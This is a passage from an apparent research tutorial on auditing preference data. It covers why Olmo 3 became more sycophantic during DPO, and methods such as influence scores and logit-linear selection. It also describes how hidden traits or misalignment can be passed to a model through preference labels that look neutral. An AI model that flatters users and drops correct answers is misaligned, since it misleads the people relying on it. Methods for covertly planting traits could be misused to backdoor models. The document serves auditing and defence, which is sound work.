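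| Measure | Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Cosine with the behavior's gradient | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Precision | Gradient size alone | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Precision | Random | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| AUC | Cosine with the behavior's gradient | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| AUC | Gradient size alone | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

Without the size control, a precision of 0.40 would look like a success, since it is more than four times chance. The control does just as well because GRPO compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt, and the model doesn't learn from that prompt if all the rewards are equal. The planted bonus made the rewards unequal, so the steps that contained boosted rollouts had larger gradients. Both rankings had found the steps at which the model learned something. Among those steps, no method did noticeably better than random,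 and none could have, because this test used a single gradient for all the rollouts in a step.

The finer test used a separate gradient for each response, but its results varied between runs. Cosine similarity did better than chance in runs 2 and 3, and gradient size did so in runs 1 and 3. When Nautiyal sampled new responses from the same checkpoint in run 2, the AUC for cosine similarity fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Relying on one run or one round of sampling could therefore have been misleading.

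The choice of target mattered too. The gradient of the QZXBT tokens had cosines of 0.11 to 0.30 with a target taken from the model's real responses, but only −0.11 to 0.00 with a target that Nautiyal built by placing QZXBT at the start of a reply. This is another reason to build the behavior measure for OLMo 2 from requests with a formatting instruction attached.

Only some of this carries over to DPO. Every DPO pair has a positive weight, so gradient size can't simply identify the steps at which training happened, and Nautiyal notes that the effect may differ under DPO. DPO data is also fixed in advance, which probably makes runs more alike than in reinforcement learning. But gradient size still varies between pairs, and tends to be larger for low margins and long responses. If ranking pairs by gradient size worked as well as ranking them by influence, the influence scores would have added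 little information beyond difficulty and length.

Gradient size should be a weaker baseline in a preference dataset because it has no sign. The poem pair rewards compliance, while the pair about the children's television show rewards refusal. Their gradients could be the same size, so size alone wouldn't show which pair to remove. The sign didn't matter for Nautiyal's boosted rollouts because they all rewarded the same behavior.

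### Sycophancy without sycophantic pairs

Olmo 3's sycophancy rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs that they had flagged with Goodfire's probe method, but this did little to undo the rise.

The researchers then looked for pairs that could have taught the behavior directly and found none. Only 4% of the Dolci pairs contain a multi-turn conversation, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 pairs. In those 11, the user typically asks the model to update something it missed, and both responses do so.

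Judging by their content, the labels mostly discourage sycophancy, which weighs against the possibility that the model instead learned a general habit of agreeing with users. An LLM judge found agreement with the user's view in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one of the two responses endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen response 10.6% of the time.

The cause was largely the choice of models that wrote the responses. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. On the same test, Qwen3-32B abandons a correct answer 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6%. Blank and colleagues generated new responses to the same prompts with other combinations of source models and trained Olmo 3 on each. They compared the trained model's sycophancy with

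$$\ln\frac{\text{sycophancy rate of the chosen source}}{\text{sycophancy rate of the rejected source}},$$

which explained 76% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.76$).

That figure depends heavily on Qwen3-0.6B, whose very low rate produces extreme ratios. Among the ten published combinations without it, the ratio explains only about 20% of the variation. In one of them, training on pairs that chose Qwen3-14B's responses over Qwen3-4B's raised Olmo 3's sycophancy rate to 24.5%, even though the 14B model is slightly less sycophantic than the 4B model (5.3% compared with 6.7%). That result is hard to reconcile with the explanation, so some other difference between stronger and weaker models probably contributes.

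The source models matter, whatever the exact mechanism. Blank and colleagues repeated the test on Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1. With its original preference data, in which GPT had judged responses from many models, DPO lowered the sycophancy rate from 11% to 7%. With the same prompts but responses from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, DPO raised the rate to 27%.

The contrast between the chosen and rejected responses also matters. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone brought Olmo 3 to only 21%, while six other methods that use both gave rates at least as high as DPO's.

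### How small pushes add up

Suppose 125,000 pairs each push a model toward sycophancy by 0.02 units on average, and other differences between the responses add a random push with a standard deviation of 1. About 50.8% of the pairs then push toward sycophancy and the rest push away from it, so a reader can learn almost nothing about the average push from a single pair.

Over the whole dataset, the consistent part adds up to 125,000 × 0.02 = 2,500. The random part partly cancels out and grows only with the square root of the number of pairs, to about 350. The consistent part therefore ends up about seven times as large as the random part, even though it is barely detectable in any single pair.

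The results for random subsets of the Qwen pairs fit this picture, because sycophancy rose gradually as Blank and colleagues added data.

| Random pairs used for training | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

However, small average pushes don't fully explain why filtering failed. In the invented example, a score that measured every push exactly would identify the 900 pairs with the strongest pushes toward sycophancy. Those pairs average almost 2.8 units each, so removing them would cancel the entire 2,500. Filtering fails if the scores barely track the pushes, or if no pairs push much harder toward sycophancy than the rest.

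Blank and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities with a second ranking method, logit-linear selection. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, developed it to find pairs that push slightly toward a chosen behavior. It describes the behavior with a system prompt $s$, an instruction placed before the conversation, such as "always respond in Spanish". The score is the amount by which this instruction favors the chosen response over the rejected one:

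$$\big[\log P(y_w|x,s) - \log P(y_w|x)\big] - \big[\log P(y_l|x,s) - \log P(y_l|x)\big].$$

The method assumes that a response's log-probability is approximately a dot product of two vectors, one for the system prompt and one for the prompt and response together. The score is then also approximately a dot product, between the direction that represents the behavior and the difference between the two responses' vectors. It resembles an influence score without curvature, but computing it requires only log-probabilities, not gradients. Training on many pairs with small positive scores should move the model along the behavior's direction, as if it had received a system prompt instructing that behavior.

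In the experiments by Aden-Ali and colleagues, a model trained on pairs selected for Spanish responded in Spanish, although the original dataset contained no Spanish. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain that the researchers first filtered out pairs directly related to the target behavior. Inspecting the selected pairs one by one could therefore have been misleading.

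The method hardly worked on the Qwen pairs in Dolci. Blank and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on the 25,000 pairs with the highest scores for giving in to social pressure. The resulting model was at most 3 points more sycophantic than one trained on 25,000 random pairs. The same procedure did increase sycophancy on Tülu 2.5, a mixture of ordinary preference datasets.

The success on Tülu 2.5 makes it less likely that the method can't detect sycophancy. A better explanation may be that the Qwen pairs are too similar for any ranking to separate, since they all contrast the same two models. But neither the probe nor logit-linear selection directly measures a pair's effect on the trained model. A gradient method with a suitable target might still find differences that both missed.

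The cause of harmful compliance in OLMo 2 was concentrated in a much smaller share of the data. Goodfire eliminated most of the behavior by removing about 8% of the pairs, and the top-ranked pairs visibly rewarded it. The responses came from 20 models, so some pairs contrasted compliance with refusal and others contrasted something else, which allowed the probe to separate them. The two cases differ in how widely the cause was spread over the data, and a researcher has to retrain to find out which kind of case they have.

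### From a slight preference to a large change

A small average bias in the data can also cause a large change in behavior. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes the optimal model for the reinforcement learning objective that DPO also starts from. It shows that optimizing a reward makes a behavior more common if that behavior is overrepresented among high-reward responses.

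In the simplest case, every sycophantic response gets a reward higher by a fixed amount $d$. This multiplies the odds of a sycophantic response by $e^{d/\beta}$. Suppose judges prefer the sycophantic response 53% of the time, which under Bradley-Terry corresponds to $d = 0.12$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3, and a model that was sycophantic 12% of the time becomes sycophantic 31% of the time. Real training stops before reaching this optimum, but the calculation shows how labels that look nearly neutral could more than double the rate of a behavior.

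The chosen numbers closely match Olmo 3's rates only by coincidence. In Dolci, the chosen responses agreed with users slightly less often than the rejected ones, so a preference for agreement can't explain the increase.

### Traits passed through neutral preference data

The pairs in Dolci are ordinary questions and answers, and some might contain subtle sycophancy that the judge missed. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, avoided this problem by using number sequences. They had Qwen2.5-7B write five continuations for each sequence. A second copy of the model, with a system prompt telling it that it loved a particular animal, judged the continuations.

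For each continuation, the researchers computed how much more probable it was with that system prompt than with a neutral one. They used the continuation with the largest increase as the chosen response and the one with the smallest as the rejected response. They used up to 30,000 of these pairs for DPO, then asked the trained model to pick its favorite animal from a list.

With a cat-loving judge, the model's preference for cats rose by 5.5 relative to a control model, on the researchers' measure. When the researchers swapped the labels, it fell by 7.9. The swap is an important control because the model saw exactly the same text in both cases and only the direction of the preference changed. The effect was weakest for pandas, and results weren't always consistent across animals.

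Magistrali and colleagues describe the labels as a channel that carries one bit per pair. But the judge's scores also determined which two of the five continuations formed the pair. There are 20 ways to pick a chosen and a rejected response from five, or about 4.3 bits. The effect might be smaller in a normal preference dataset, where the judge only labels two given responses.

If no single pair reveals a trait, an auditor could examine the dataset as a whole. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents SALVE, a method that looks for a prompt describing what a dataset teaches. Given preference pairs that logit-linear selection had picked to transmit sycophancy or misalignment, SALVE recovered prompts that reflected the hidden trait. The method could identify an unexpected behavior before anyone has built a measure for it, but it wouldn't show which pairs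 to remove.

### From single pairs to whole groups

Removing one source of data, such as all responses from one model, tests a group of pairs rather than single pairs. The usual way to score a group is to add up its members' influence scores, which takes almost no extra computation. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, compared these sums with the actual effects of retraining without the group. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets and removed groups of 0.25% to 25% of the examples. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was at least 0.89.

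The predictions were usually too small because the influence function uses the curvature of the full dataset, but removing a group also removes its share of that curvature. If a group provides 40 of 100 units of curvature in some direction, only 60 remain after it is removed, so the parameters move 100/60, or about 1.7, times as far as predicted. For a single example, the difference is negligible.

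Redundancy has a similar effect. When many pairs train nearly the same behavior, removing any one of them changes little, so the sum of their individual effects underestimates the effect of removing them all. When similar pairs are added, the sum overestimates their combined effect, because each new pair contributes less than the one before.

Adding up individual scores predicts a group's effect least accurately when the examples are similar. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* tested groups of similar examples on six combinations of dataset and model, including neural networks. The rank correlation between summed scores and retraining results ranged from strong to nearly zero. The paper's correction adds a term for how much the examples' effects overlap, which raised the correlation by up to 0.67.

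The correction also helped the researchers choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B. They selected 5% of a pool of 270,000 examples and averaged the model's scores on seven tasks.

| Selection | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.0 |
| Highest influence | 57.3 |
| Highest influence, with the correction | 66.9 |

Training on the examples with the highest influence gave a GSM8K score of 19, compared with 47 for random examples. Individually influential examples can therefore make a poor training set, and removing them can leave many similar examples behind.

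A source's size is also an unreliable guide to its influence. Koh and colleagues compared crowdworkers who had written examples for a language task and found no correlation between how many examples a worker wrote and that worker's influence. Small sources of preference data are therefore worth testing too.

### A validation checklist

Before concluding that a ranking has found the cause of a behavior, a practitioner should run these checks.

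1. Compare the top-ranked pairs with random ones. Remove the top-ranked pairs, the bottom-ranked pairs and several random sets of the same size, retraining each time. If the scores have the right sign, removing the two ends should move the behavior in opposite directions relative to the random sets.

2. Rank the pairs by gradient size alone and remove the same number. In DPO, it is also worth ranking them by margin and by response length. If any of these does as well as the influence scores, there is no evidence that the direction of the gradients mattered.

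3. Try a simple classifier or an LLM judge that rates only the content. Goodfire's judge beat the probe when they removed just 3,000 pairs, so a baseline of this kind can win. Compare the methods by the behavior of the retrained models, not by how many bad-looking pairs each one finds.

4. Repeat every condition with several seeds, using the same seeds for each version of the data. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of traits that pass through a judge's scores, gives a useful formula. With $n$ pairs of runs, the smallest effect that a test will detect 80% of the time is $2.8/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations. Five pairs can detect an effect of about 1.25 standard deviations, and it takes about 32 to detect half a standard deviation. The formula is somewhat optimistic for very small numbers of runs.

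5. Keep some behavior prompts separate from the start. Use one set to compute the scores and choose settings such as the probe's layer, and another to evaluate the retrained models. The second set should come from a different source but include the conditions that trigger the behavior, such as a word limit.

6. Remove whole sources as well as single pairs. Group the pairs by the models that wrote the responses, by the judge and by the original dataset, then remove one group at a time. Compare each result with removing an equal number of random pairs. If a source is too large to remove, keep its prompts and generate new responses with other models.

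Reversing the labels of an entire source is a useful test but can be a bad remedy. When Blank and colleagues reversed the Qwen pairs, Olmo 3's sycophancy rate fell to 0.6%, but its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell, from 56% to 39%. More than a fifth of its answers didn't contain a readable choice.

The pattern of results suggests what to do next.

| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
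|---|---|---|
| Removing top-ranked pairs works better than every control | The cause is concentrated in pairs the ranking can find | Read a sample, then remove or relabel the pairs |
| Removing pairs with large gradients works equally well | The ranking mostly reflects difficulty or length | Compare pairs with similar margins and lengths |
| Removing pairs flagged by a classifier works equally well | The cause is visible in the content | Use the classifier |
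| Only removing or replacing a source works | The cause is spread across that source | Change the models or the judge behind it |
| Nothing works | The cause may lie in an earlier training stage, or the measure may be too noisy | Test the model from before DPO and add seeds |

Testing the original dataset and six changed versions with five seeds each takes 35 runs. At about $210 per run on Dolci, that would cost about $7,400, over ten times the estimated cost of scoring the pairs with gradients. It therefore makes sense to begin with the top-ranked, random and whole-source removals, and add the other controls if the ranking appears to work.
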